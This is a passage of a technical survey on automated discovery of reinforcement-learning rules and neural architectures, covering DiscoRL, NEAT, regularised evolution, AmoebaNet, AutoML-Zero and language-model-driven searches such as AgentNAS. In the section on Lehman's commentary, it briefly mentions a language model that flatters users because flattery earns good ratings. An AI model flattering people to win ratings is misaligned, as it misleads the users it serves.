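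Running the discovery process on the 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57. New agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than every earlier published rule in the paper's comparison. The interquartile mean drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few games with very high scores cannot dominate the result. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Disco57 also took less time to run than MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

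However, the outer loop had tuned Disco57 on these same games, so 13.86 measures performance on its training tasks. Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the rule generalizes. According to the reading notes, Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It also reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that people often add.

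A second rule, Disco103, came from a larger set of environments that added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a collection of tasks in three-dimensional mazes. It matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it on every other benchmark in the main comparison. Its ProcGen and DMLab-30 scores, like its Atari scores, are training results, but Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban were not used in its discovery. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban. Oh and colleagues conclude that discovery improves with more experience and with environments that are more numerous, varied and complex. Comparing the two rules can't separate these causes, because Disco103 also used almost twice the computation. Discovering Disco103 took 206 agents running on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, while Disco57 took 128 agents on 1,024 cores for 64 hours.

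The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or roughly three full training runs on each game. A research group might run many more experiments than that while designing an algorithm by hand, but few have a thousand TPU cores to run them all at once.

The predictions with no preset meaning contained information that a value function does not. They often spiked shortly before a large reward and carried information about how random the agent's policy was about to become. They also depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did. Altering the predictions for later steps strongly changed the targets for the current step, so the meta-network had learned its own form of bootstrapping. Researchers still cannot fully explain what each number represents.

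### Tests by other researchers

Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103 with their code. Outside researchers have since tested the rule in new settings and repeated the discovery procedure on a much smaller scale.

In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran a new discovery using 16 random neural networks as environments instead of human-designed games. The run took about 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the evaluation, including six human-designed ones. On those six, it scored below DQN, a hand-designed algorithm published in 2015, and beat Disco103 on only one. This supports the claim that the procedure can improve a rule from random weights, but one run this small can't confirm or refute the scores in *Nature*.

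Gaspard's results for Disco103 itself are more surprising. The released rule beat DQN on only two of the six human-designed tasks:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Four of these are Atari games from Disco103's own discovery set. The agents in this experiment were small networks that received the console's 128 bytes of memory and trained for 4 million steps, whereas the published evaluation used large networks that received images and trained for 200 million steps. The rule's advantage therefore seems to depend on the size of the agent, its input or the length of training, but this experiment doesn't show which. The margin on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between runs.

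Another test changes the environment during training. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reversed the effect of each action in Breakout partway through. Agents using the DiscoRL rule had a return of 9.80 before the change and 8.76 at the end, while the standard algorithms A2C and PPO ended at 5.22 and 5.32. In a companion experiment, removing an auxiliary prediction from the agent severely impaired recovery from the same kind of reversal in a large grid world, but in a small one it barely changed the final result and slightly sped up adaptation.

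In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning, a situation that was not part of the algorithm's discovery. In short runs of a navigation task, the pair's return rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained Disco103 agent with its original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The gain had come from the partner or from habits that worked only within that pair. With eight times more training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their training partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

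### Choosing the outer loop

In a *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL, Joel Lehman considers the new search space its main conceptual advance. The space is wide enough to contain original algorithms and smooth enough for gradients to work in. He argues that it also excludes radically different ideas of reinforcement learning, because people would have to expand the space first. It also leaves out problems such as writing a good reward function. If a language model flatters its users because flattery earns good ratings, its reward is flawed, and a better update rule would not fix that. Lehman doesn't think the result means that AI design without human guidance is close, and he doubts that a long series of small gradient steps can produce endless innovation. He suggests that language models that write code might explore algorithms more as a research community does, and he names evolution as another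 option. He still expects AI to take a growing part in designing algorithms, and he worries that this could speed up a technology the world is not ready for.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, had already compared several of these options. They tried four ways of producing a learned component:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network directly, with evolution strategies in most cases and meta-gradients for LPG.
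- **Black-box distillation** trains a second network, of the same size or with layers half as wide, to copy the first one's outputs on artificial inputs.
- **Symbolic distillation** searches for a formula that reproduces the network's outputs.
- **Language-model proposal** starts from a known algorithm. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, suggests changes to the code, receives the score of each attempt and tries again.

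The components ranged from a small part of PPO to a complete update rule. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each one, except LPG and one pre-trained optimiser, on either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They then tested them on the training environments, other robots, a pole-balancing task and a version of Crafter. They meta-trained LPG on grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar.

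| Learned component | Best in the training environments | Best in other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in PPO on large policy changes (7 inputs) | Black-box network and its distilled copies | Language model |
| Simple optimiser (8 inputs) | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN, an optimiser with extra information about training progress and inactive units (20 inputs) | Black-box network or same-size copy | Black-box network or same-size copy |
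| OPEN with memory | Black-box network | Language model |
| LPG | No comparison | Distilled copies, by an uncertain margin |

The language model's formulas transferred well partly because they resembled formulas people had already written. PPO penalises an update that changes an action's probability too much. If the new probability is 1.5 times the old one and the action was better than expected by 1, the usual PPO penalty is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. The formula the language model proposed after training on Ant gives (ln 1.5 − 0.2)², or about 0.04. Both penalties are zero for small changes and grow for large ones. For OPEN with memory, the best proposal was very similar to Adam. These results give limited support to Lehman's hope for wider exploration, although the language model used, o3-mini, is now old.

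The language model also had an advantage in the comparison because its optimisers used a learning rate tuned separately for each test environment, which amounts to a few trial runs on the test. The language model failed badly with OPEN's 20 inputs, and many of its programs produced errors. Symbolic distillation also failed with these inputs. After training on Ant, it returned a formula that doesn't use the current gradient and changes every weight by nearly the same amount, about −0.0004 plus some noise.

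Of these methods, black-box learning takes the most compute, because every step of the outer loop requires many agents to train in the environment. Distillation needs no further play except to check the copies. The language-model method needs only tens of candidates and produces plain-language explanations of them, while the black-box networks are almost impossible to interpret. Goldie and colleagues left out direct evolution of formulas because it would take much more compute. The search that found Lion, an optimiser for ordinary training, evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run. But direct evolution can work on small problems. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched over graphs of simple operations that compute an agent's loss. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the hand-written rule behind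 the 0.72 target above. When started from DQN, it found variants that also worked on new control tasks and Atari games.

Goldie and colleagues recommend a language model when the component has a few understandable inputs, a good algorithm exists to start from, and the user can tune settings in the new environment. For a component with many inputs, they consider a black-box network practically the only choice. They also advise trying a same-size copy of any network that has no memory or only a short one, since this sometimes improves transfer and takes little compute. They see little reason to use symbolic distillation when a language model has a starting point. These conclusions rest on one meta-training run per component and training set, because more runs would have taken too much compute.

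The comparison also doesn't show whether DiscoRL's choice of outer loop was the better one, since no component was optimized with both evolution strategies and meta-gradients. Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work by Jackson and colleagues in which evolution often found the better algorithm. But evolution needs larger populations for larger rules, and LPG already has about 200,000 meta-parameters, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN.

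## Running an evolutionary search over architectures

An evolutionary search keeps a set of candidate architectures, called the population, and replaces its members over many cycles. People make most of the important choices before the first cycle, including how to describe a network and which parts it may contain.

### The steps of a search

1. Choose an encoding, the description that the search copies and changes. A direct encoding lists every unit and connection, or every layer. An indirect encoding gives rules for building the network. It is shorter, but one changed rule can alter the network in many places.
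2. Define the search space by fixing which parts the encoding may name and how they may connect. A narrow space full of good networks is easy to search but contains few surprises.
3. Create the population. The first candidates can be random, as small as possible, or copies of a design that already works.
4. Make new candidates. Mutation changes one parent, for example by replacing a 3 × 3 convolution (a layer that slides a small filter over an image) with a 5 × 5 one. Crossover combines two parents. Many searches only mutate, because combining two different networks often breaks what worked in each. *HAT* (2020), a search for fast translation models, used both. It ran for 30 rounds, and each population of 125 consisted of 25 parents, 50 mutated copies and 50 crosses.
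5. Train and score each candidate. Full training takes too long for thousands of candidates, so most searches use a shorter run or a smaller network. Broken candidates need a score too. Zhang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *EVOM*, evolve networks that control simulated robots, and they give −1000 to any candidate that fails to compile, outputs the wrong shape or crashes in training.
6. Select the survivors. Zhang and colleagues keep 16 candidates, create 16 more in each generation and retain the best 16 of the 32. With this scheme, machines that finish early stand idle until the slowest candidate is ready. Other searches avoid the wait by replacing one candidate at a time.
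7. Stop after a fixed number of candidates or when the budget runs out. EVOM stops after 20 generations, which makes 336 candidates including the first 16.
8. Retrain the winner from new random weights with the full budget. EVOM trains each candidate for 100,000 steps during the search and the winner for 5 million.

### How NEAT grows a network

NEAT evolves a network's weights together with its structure, so its population soon contains networks of different shapes and sizes. This makes crossover difficult. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) gives the example of two networks that compute the same function but list their three hidden units (those between the inputs and the outputs) in different orders, A, B, C and C, B, A. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and the rest from the other has either C, B, C, which lacks A,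 or A, B, A, which lacks C.

NEAT uses innovation numbers to avoid the problem. Each connection is a gene that records the two units it joins, its weight, whether it is switched on, and its innovation number, which comes from a global counter. A new connection gets the next number, and every descendant that inherits the connection keeps that number. If the highest number so far is 6, adding a connection creates gene 7. Inserting a unit into an existing connection then switches that connection off and creates genes 8 and 9, one on each side of the new unit. The incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and the outgoing one inherits the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

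Crossover then lines up genes by number. Suppose one parent has genes 1 to 5 and 8, and the other has 1 to 7, 9 and 10. The child inherits each of genes 1 to 5 from a randomly chosen parent, and the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

Species, NEAT's second device, protect new structures. A new unit or connection usually lowers fitness until its weights have had some generations to adapt, and by then competitors would normally have eliminated it. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, using the distance

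$$\delta=\frac{c_1E}{N}+\frac{c_2D}{N}+c_3\overline{W}.$$

E is the number of genes numbered beyond the other parent's range, D is the number of other unmatched genes, and W̄ is the average weight difference in shared genes. N is the number of genes in the larger network, or 1 if both networks have fewer than 20. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4 and the species limit to 3. The two parents above have E = 2 and D = 3. If their shared weights differ by 0.5 on average, δ is 5.2, so they belong to different species.

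The algorithm then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to the total of these adjusted fitnesses. For example, suppose one species has ten established networks with a fitness of 9 each, and another has two networks with a new unit and a fitness of 6 each. After the division, their totals are 9 and 6, so the second species gets 40% of the offspring. Without the division, it would get about 12%.

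The third device is growth from minimal networks. The first generation has no hidden units, only direct connections from inputs to outputs, and new structure lasts only if it helps, so the search has few weights to adjust at any stage. This growth depends on dividing the population into species, because larger networks would otherwise disappear before they became useful.

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested NEAT on XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one hidden unit to solve it. All 100 runs succeeded, and on average they took 32 generations and produced solutions with 2.35 hidden units. On the harder task of balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times faster than a method that evolved only weights and 25 times faster than one that used an indirect encoding. Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed NEAT's components one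 at a time and concluded that all of them are necessary.

Zacharopoulos, Bekou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRON* that listing every connection directly becomes impractical for deep networks with millions of weights. HyperNEAT, a later version of NEAT, evolves a small network that computes each connection's weight from the positions of the two units it joins. This produces large, regular networks from short descriptions, but the advantage shrinks on problems that need irregular connections. TRON builds its starting networks from maps of interactions between proteins and protects new species for a period. Compared only with other evolutionary methods, it had the best results on three classification datasets and most of three regression datasets, but it required more computation.

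### Evolving modules with CoDeepNEAT

CoDeepNEAT applies NEAT's way of growing structures to whole layers. It evolves populations of modules, which are small groups of layers, together with a population of blueprints, which specify a module population for each position in a network and how to connect the positions. To score a blueprint, the search fills each position with a module from the specified population and trains the assembled network. Every module in it receives the network's score. Because a module appears in many networks, the search can favour modules that work well with a variety of others. A blueprint can also use one module several times, so a large network doesn't need a long description.

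According to *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, CoDeepNEAT evolved image-captioning networks that improved by 15% on Show&Tell, the best human-designed network at the time, and were built from the same kinds of components. One of these networks repeated a module of two recurrent layers three times and had several parallel paths that merged at the end. Later searches from a generic starting point achieved the best results of their time in classifying online comments and chest X-rays.

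CoDeepNEAT's parallel paths departed from human designs, but the method has not yet produced a design principle that replaced those designs. People designed transformers and diffusion networks, which became dominant soon afterwards. The textbook's assessment carries some weight because Miikkulainen, one of its co-authors, helped to develop CoDeepNEAT.

### Regularised evolution

Regularised evolution, also called ageing evolution, is simpler than NEAT. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, use no crossover and no species, and ordinary training sets the weights. In the pseudocode, P is the population size, S the sample size and C the total number of candidates:

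```
population = empty queue
history = empty list

repeat P times:
    model = random architecture
    model.score = train_and_validate(model)
    add model to the end of population and to history

repeat until history contains C models:
    sample = S random models from population
    parent = model in sample with the highest score
    child = mutated copy of parent's architecture
    child.score = train_and_validate(child)
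    add child to the end of population and to history
    remove the model at the front of population (the oldest)

return the model in history with the highest score
```

Suppose the population has five candidates. From oldest to newest, A scores 91, B 92, C 93, D 90 and E 94. With a sample size of three, one cycle could go as follows:

1. The random sample contains A, B and D.
2. B has the highest score of these three and becomes the parent. C and E score higher but are not in the sample.
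3. The search mutates a copy of B to make F, which trains and scores, say, 91.
4. F joins the end of the queue and A leaves because it is the oldest. D stays, although its score is the lowest.

The population is now B, C, D, E and F. The usual form of this method removes the worst candidate in the sample, so it would have deleted D instead of A. Deletion by age will remove even the best candidate, E, at the end of the fourth cycle from now.

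Deleting good candidates makes sense because scores depend partly on chance, such as the random starting weights. In a simulation, Real and colleagues gave this noise a standard deviation of one percentage point, to match what they had observed in real networks. With that much noise, about 450 of 20,000 candidates would score at least two points too high. Suppose E is one of them, scoring 94 with an architecture that normally scores 92. If the search deleted only low scorers, E could stay in the population indefinitely and win every sample it appeared in until another candidate beat 94. Much of the search would then go to testing variations of an ordinary design.

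When the search deletes models by age, E's design can outlast E only through its descendants, which train from new random weights and get their own scores. If they score about 92, they have no special advantage. A good architecture lasts because it scores well each time it is trained.

The final choice still depends partly on luck, because the algorithm returns the highest-scoring candidate in the whole history, including deleted ones. Real and colleagues reduced this risk by enlarging and retraining the best 20 candidates from each run before choosing one.

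They also compared the two deletion rules on five combinations of dataset and search space. Deletion by age gave significantly higher accuracy in four, and the runs in the fifth were extremely short. The simulation involved no neural networks and was difficult only because of the noise. The rules did equally well on easy versions of it, and deletion by age did better on harder ones. Real and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for their explanation.

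### The AmoebaNet experiment

The search for AmoebaNet used a search space that other researchers had designed for reinforcement learning. Every network in it is a stack of normal cells, which preserve the image size, and reduction cells, which shrink it. Each cell contains five combinations. A combination takes two earlier outputs, applies one of eight operations to each and adds the results. The search designs one cell of each kind, and people set the number of cells and their width.

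The first combination can take its inputs from two earlier outputs, and the fifth from six. This allows (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 8¹⁰, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, descriptions of one cell and about 3 × 10²⁹ of a pair, although many describe the same network. A mutation usually changes one operation or one input. In 5% of cases it changes nothing, so the search trains the same architecture again.

Real and colleagues used a population of 100 and samples of 25. Each run evaluated 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, training each for 25 passes through the data. It took about seven days on 450 graphics processors. The team named the winner AmoebaNet-A, enlarged it and trained it again on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes:

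| Network | Who or what designed it | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Path-Net-131 | People | 79.5 | 81.5% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 82.7% |
| PNASNet-5 | Progressive search | 86.1 | 82.9% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 86.7 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged further | Evolution | 469 | 83.9% |

The last result was a record in 2018, but the extra 1.1 points came from making the same design more than five times larger. At similar sizes, AmoebaNet-A matched the other automated designs and beat the best human-designed one by 1.3 points. One training technique accounts for about 0.3 points of AmoebaNet-A's accuracy, so the architecture may not account for the whole lead.

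The comparison of search methods was better controlled, because Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the same space with the same training code. Evolution improved fastest at first, reaching half of its eventual accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning needed. By 20,000 candidates, the two had similar accuracy and both were ahead of random search. After enlargement, the evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning. These results favour evolution mainly when a search must stop early. How much either method gains over random search depends heavily on the search space.

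### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) applied a similar method to translation. The original Transformer has an encoder that reads a sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The search could change both, building each encoder cell from six blocks and each decoder cell from eight. Each block has 11 settings, such as its inputs, layer types and activation functions. Two more settings specify how many times to repeat the encoder and decoder cells. Together, these settings allow about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ architectures.

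Because most random starting networks would be poor in such a large space, So and colleagues put the Transformer into the first population and found this was necessary for strong results. They kept 100 candidates and drew samples of 30 to choose parents and to decide which candidate to remove. Unlike Real and colleagues, they removed the worst candidate in the sample and ignored age. Every setting had a 2.5% chance of mutating, so a child differed from its parent in about four of the 156 settings.

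Each candidate trained on one of 200 TPU chips. Fully training a standard Transformer took ten hours on one chip, and no smaller task predicted the final results well enough. The search therefore trained every candidate briefly and continued training only those that beat the population's average.

The Evolved Transformer beat the original Transformer on three translation tasks and one language-modelling task. Its largest version set a record on English-to-German translation with a score of 29.8 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations). A smaller version matched the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and at 7 million weights the evolved design scored 0.7 BLEU higher than the original.

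The advantage over a carefully trained Transformer was modest. In *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a standard large Transformer reached 29.2 on the same task, and a random search over parts of a larger network found one that scored 29.7. The training methods differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the architecture, but they make a large effect unlikely.

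### Evolving a whole learning program

The searches for AmoebaNet and the Evolved Transformer both started from layers that people had designed. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed both the layers and the training method. Its candidates are short programs with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and changes the memory. Each instruction applies one of 65 operations, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. The set excludes derivatives and machine learning concepts.

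The search deletes the oldest programs and starts from empty programs in its main experiments. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one function, or changes one argument, such as a memory address. One processor core can test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second because the tasks are tiny.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even when the search was limited to the necessary operations and the right program length, only about one in ten million randomly sampled programs beat a hand-written method for linear regression. Evolution was five times more efficient than random search. Its lead grew on harder problems, and random search found no solution when the data came from a small neural network.

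The result of that experiment depended on the number of tasks. With a single task, the search copied the structure of the network that had generated the data and wrote its weights into the program as constants. With 100 tasks, each with different weights, constants no longer worked, so the search produced code for backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, and used it to learn the weights. The researchers had made this rediscovery easier by restricting the operations to those that such a network needs.

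A second experiment lifted most of these restrictions. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. After further tuning of its constants, the best program reached 84.06% on full-size CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear method, both tuned with the same total computation. The best program added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and accumulated its weights over training. People already used close relatives of all these techniques. The programs couldn't express convolution, which is essential in good image networks, so the best program's accuracy was far below that of the best image classifiers of the time.

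Real, Liang and colleagues also tested whether the search adapts programs to the task. They started from the working neural network and gave it only 80 training examples. Programs that added noise inside the network appeared in 8 of 30 runs, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. When training was limited to 10 passes through the data, programs that gradually lowered the learning rate appeared in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 with 100 passes.

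Moving a program to new tasks required manual work. A line of code might compute a learning rate from unrelated values that happened to give a good number on the search tasks. The researchers had to recognise such lines and replace them with tunable constants.

### What became of the evolved designs

Most networks in production still use standard human designs. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* reports that people usually choose the original Transformer, the original LSTM (a recurrent unit with a memory cell) and the traditional MobileNet (a compact image network) over improved versions from automated search. It suggests that hardware and software companies didn't adopt the new versions because the gains were too small and the implementations weren't stable enough.

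Search has been more useful where a network must be fast or small. The translation models in *HAT* were up to three times faster and up to 3.7 times smaller than the large Transformer. A version of AmoebaNet won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training an ImageNet classifier, at $49.30, although people had modified the evolved design by hand. Researchers are still searching for better Transformers. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) varies how a translation model computes attention, the operation that relates words to one another, and selects candidates by more than one measure of translation quality.

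### Reinforcement learning and differentiable search

Evolution can search any structure that can be encoded, mutated and scored. The encoding can grow, as in NEAT, or describe a program, as in AutoML-Zero, and the search can start from an existing design.

Reinforcement learning can search many of the same spaces, but it needs a controller like Zoph and Le's, which must learn during the search and adds more settings to tune. Their controller designed an LSTM unit more complex than the original. An evolutionary search over tree-shaped descriptions then found units with several memory cells that beat the controller's design by 1.8 points of perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word. The two searches used different spaces, so the better result may reflect the wider choice of structures more than the search method.

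Differentiable search replaces each discrete choice with a weighted mixture. If a connection could use any of three operations, the network computes all three and gradient descent adjusts their shares. If the shares end at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the search keeps the first operation. This is efficient, but the search cannot add a kind of structure that was not in the mixture from the start. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also note that the method tends to collapse towards degenerate architectures.

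So and colleagues rejected differentiable search for the Evolved Transformer because it needed too much memory and was hard to start from a known design. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) later reduced the memory problem. Its search ran on eight GPUs and found designs that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs, but it had more trouble converging as the search space grew.

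## Using a language model to write candidate architectures

In the search for AmoebaNet, a mutation could only replace one operation with another from a set of eight or change one input. A language model can read a candidate's source code and rewrite any part of it. It may add a branch, or use a technique from its training data that the people running the search had not thought to include. However, its proposals often crash and tend to resemble published networks.

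### How the loop works

The search still picks parents from an archive of scored candidates and adds their scored children to it, but a language model now does the mutation. Each candidate is a program that defines a network. The search puts the parent's code in a prompt, together with feedback such as earlier scores and error messages, and the model writes a changed version. Before training this child, the search checks that it runs and that its outputs have the right format.

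Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIR*, write the archive as a set of programs and scores, $A_t=\{(P_i,s_i)\}$, and the child as a random draw,

$$P_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\text{LLM}}\big(\cdot\mid \text{prompt}(P_t^{\text{par}},H_t)\big).$$

Here $P_t^{\text{par}}$ is the parent, $H_t$ is the feedback, and $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability distribution over the programs the model might write in reply. People could work out the probability of every possible mutation in AmoebaNet, but nobody can do this for $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$, which depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

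OpenEvolve is an open-source program that runs this kind of loop. AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve algorithms, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses one to improve the code of AI agents.

### Adding structural information to the prompt

It can be hard to see from source code how the parts of a network depend on each other. Suppose one layer outputs 64 numbers and another layer, defined much later in the file, expects 64. If the language model widens the first layer to 128 without changing the second, the program crashes.

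GraphIR adds a summary of these dependencies to the prompt. It parses the code to find the layers and operations, then traces an example input through the network to record which operation feeds which. The summary lists the required input and output formats, the parts the language model could change and the connections between them. If $G_t$ is the summary for the parent, the prompt becomes $\text{prompt}(P_t^{\text{par}},G_t,H_t)$. The language model still edits the code directly and can change anything in it.

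Liu and colleagues first asked a model 120 questions about dependencies in evolved networks, such as which operation produced a given value. Its average score was 0.406 with code alone and 0.504 with GraphIR. On questions about incompatible parts and likely failures, the score rose only from 0.17 to 0.25, so the model still got most of those wrong.

They then ran searches on CLRS, a set of 30 tasks in which a network learns to imitate classic algorithms. The search used one task, and they tested the resulting architecture on all 30. OpenEvolve's average accuracy was 62.69% without GraphIR and 89.21% with it. Part of this difference comes from OpenEvolve's poor result alone, which was well below the published average of 75.98% for Triplet-GMPNN, a human-designed network. Spark, an earlier language-model method by some of the same researchers, reached 83.91%.

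A smaller experiment on classifying short sequences compared GraphIR with other structural summaries. GraphIR averaged 71.55% over ten runs (standard deviation 2.1 points), and the best alternative averaged 70.10% over three (standard deviation 3.5 points), so the difference may be due to chance. OpenEvolve without a summary reached 59.10%, but it was run only once. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving the model some structural summary than for using GraphIR's format.

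Removing the connections from GraphIR's summary lowered accuracy from 73.53% to 71.53% and raised the number of candidates with mismatched layer sizes from 7 to 14 per search. Removing the descriptions of the parts lowered accuracy to 67.13%. However, searches with the full summary averaged more invalid candidates overall, about 20 per search, compared with 15 and 17 for the reduced versions.

### AgentNAS: the model builds the search space

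In the basic loop, the language model both invents the options and searches through them. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, separate these jobs. Their system, AgentNAS, has three phases:

1. A language model explores the dataset by running code, then proposes up to eight architectures at a time, with training settings for each. Every candidate gets a proxy evaluation, which is 30% of its planned training and at most an hour of GPU time. The model summarises the results and plans the next round. This phase ends after 160 evaluations, after 64 successful evaluations without improvement, or when the model decides to stop. The system then fully trains the eight best candidates and keeps the one with the best validation score, called the seed.
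2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Some slots hold a whole block of layers. Others sit between blocks, do nothing in the seed, and can add an operation such as normalisation. An extra slot multiplies the learning rate by a factor from 0.25 to 4.
3. Regularised evolution, with a population of 16, searches for the best combination of alternatives. It has its own budget of 160 evaluations, and the system again fully trains the best eight.

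Twenty slots with eight alternatives each allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. In a preliminary experiment, giving every operation its own slot allowed up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 tasks, including images, audio, heart recordings and chess positions. AgentNAS beat the best published result they compared it with on 11 tasks, including some results from networks that experts had designed for the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its error was 15.50%, compared with 19.39% for the expert design. On NinaPro, which involves recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, its error was 8.04%, worse than the best published result of 6.37%.

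The seeds alone beat the published results on ten tasks, so the evolution phase added only one win, on heart recordings. Its largest gain was on Spherical, a set of photographs projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. It did not improve results on Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem, or DeepSEA, a task of predicting activity in DNA.

The Darcy Flow result shows how much the third phase depends on the second. Sonnet's alternatives for the most important layers all kept the seed's method of mixing information, so evolution had no meaningfully different options to select from there. Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, included a lighter alternative, which evolution selected, improving the seed.

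### How much of the gain comes from the search

The figures above come from one run per task. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process with ten random seeds on six tasks (lower errors are better):

| Task | Average error of the language model's design | Average error after evolution | p-value for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.42% | 45.21% | 0.014 |
| CIFARTile (counting the classes in four joined photographs) | 10.34% | 9.09% | 0.042 |
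| Chesseract (predicting the result of a chess game) | 36.59% | 34.59% | 0.005 |
| NinaPro | 8.10% | 8.21% | 0.633 |
| Language (identifying the language of short words) | 1.64% | 2.10% | 0.862 |
| Darcy Flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.839 |

The average gain on Spherical was 2.2 points, about a third of the gain in the main result. The final average error was still lower than the best published error, 48.23%. Jeong and colleagues count the first three improvements as significant, but a strict correction for testing six tasks would leave only the one on Chesseract significant. On NinaPro and Language, evolution lowered the median validation error but not the test error, so it probably overfit the validation data.

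Another experiment tested whether the language model could do as well by continuing its own search as by switching to evolution. Three Claude models searched in blocks of 160 evaluations, up to a total of 480, while the validation score kept improving. Evolution started from the same points with 160 evaluations. The models improved their designs quickly and then plateaued. For the same total budget, switching to evolution gave better results in several, but not all, of the 18 combinations of task and model.

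The choice of search algorithm mattered less than the search space. In the spaces Sonnet built, random search and evolution each won on three of the six tasks. Evolution won by 2 to 5 points and random search by at most 0.8, but each comparison used only one run. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28% with 160 candidates in Sonnet's space, compared with 69.10% with 1,000 candidates in einspace, an earlier space that people had designed. However, Sonnet's own CIFARTile design already had an error of 11.20%, so random search did not improve on it.

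Better training settings could also explain some of AgentNAS's lead, because the language model chooses them along with the architecture. In one control, Jeong and colleagues kept the first architecture and gave the model 160 evaluations to tune only the settings. The error on Spherical fell from 77.32% to 68.41%, whereas changing both brought it to 45.08%. Changing both was better on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Language, tuning only the settings gave an error of 0.27%, compared with 0.85% for changing both.

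A second control used einspace's training settings to retrain the final architectures. AgentNAS still beat einspace on four of the six tasks, but its lead shrank from 27.7 points to 7.5 on Spherical and from 29 points to about 19 on CIFARTile. Einspace's settings may suit these architectures poorly, so this control could understate how good they are, but training settings clearly account for a large part of the Spherical result.

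A weaker model can design good networks and still build a bad search space. Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, produced better seeds than Sonnet on Spherical and CIFARTile. But some of the alternatives it wrote were defective, and on Language the best new architecture after evolution had an error of 52.88%, compared with 2.44% for the seed. A user could then keep the seed, but the second search would be wasted.

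### ASI-ARCH: language models run the whole search

In ASI-ARCH, language-model agents run the entire search. Xu, Liu and colleagues used it to look for better forms of linear attention (*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, 2025, since revised and retitled). In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Linear attention keeps a compact running memory of the text, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network of this type.

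One agent proposes a change and writes the code, a second trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyses the results. For each proposal, the first agent receives a parent from the ten best designs so far and four more examples from the next forty. It also receives relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 research papers. Another language model rejects ideas that are too similar to earlier ones.

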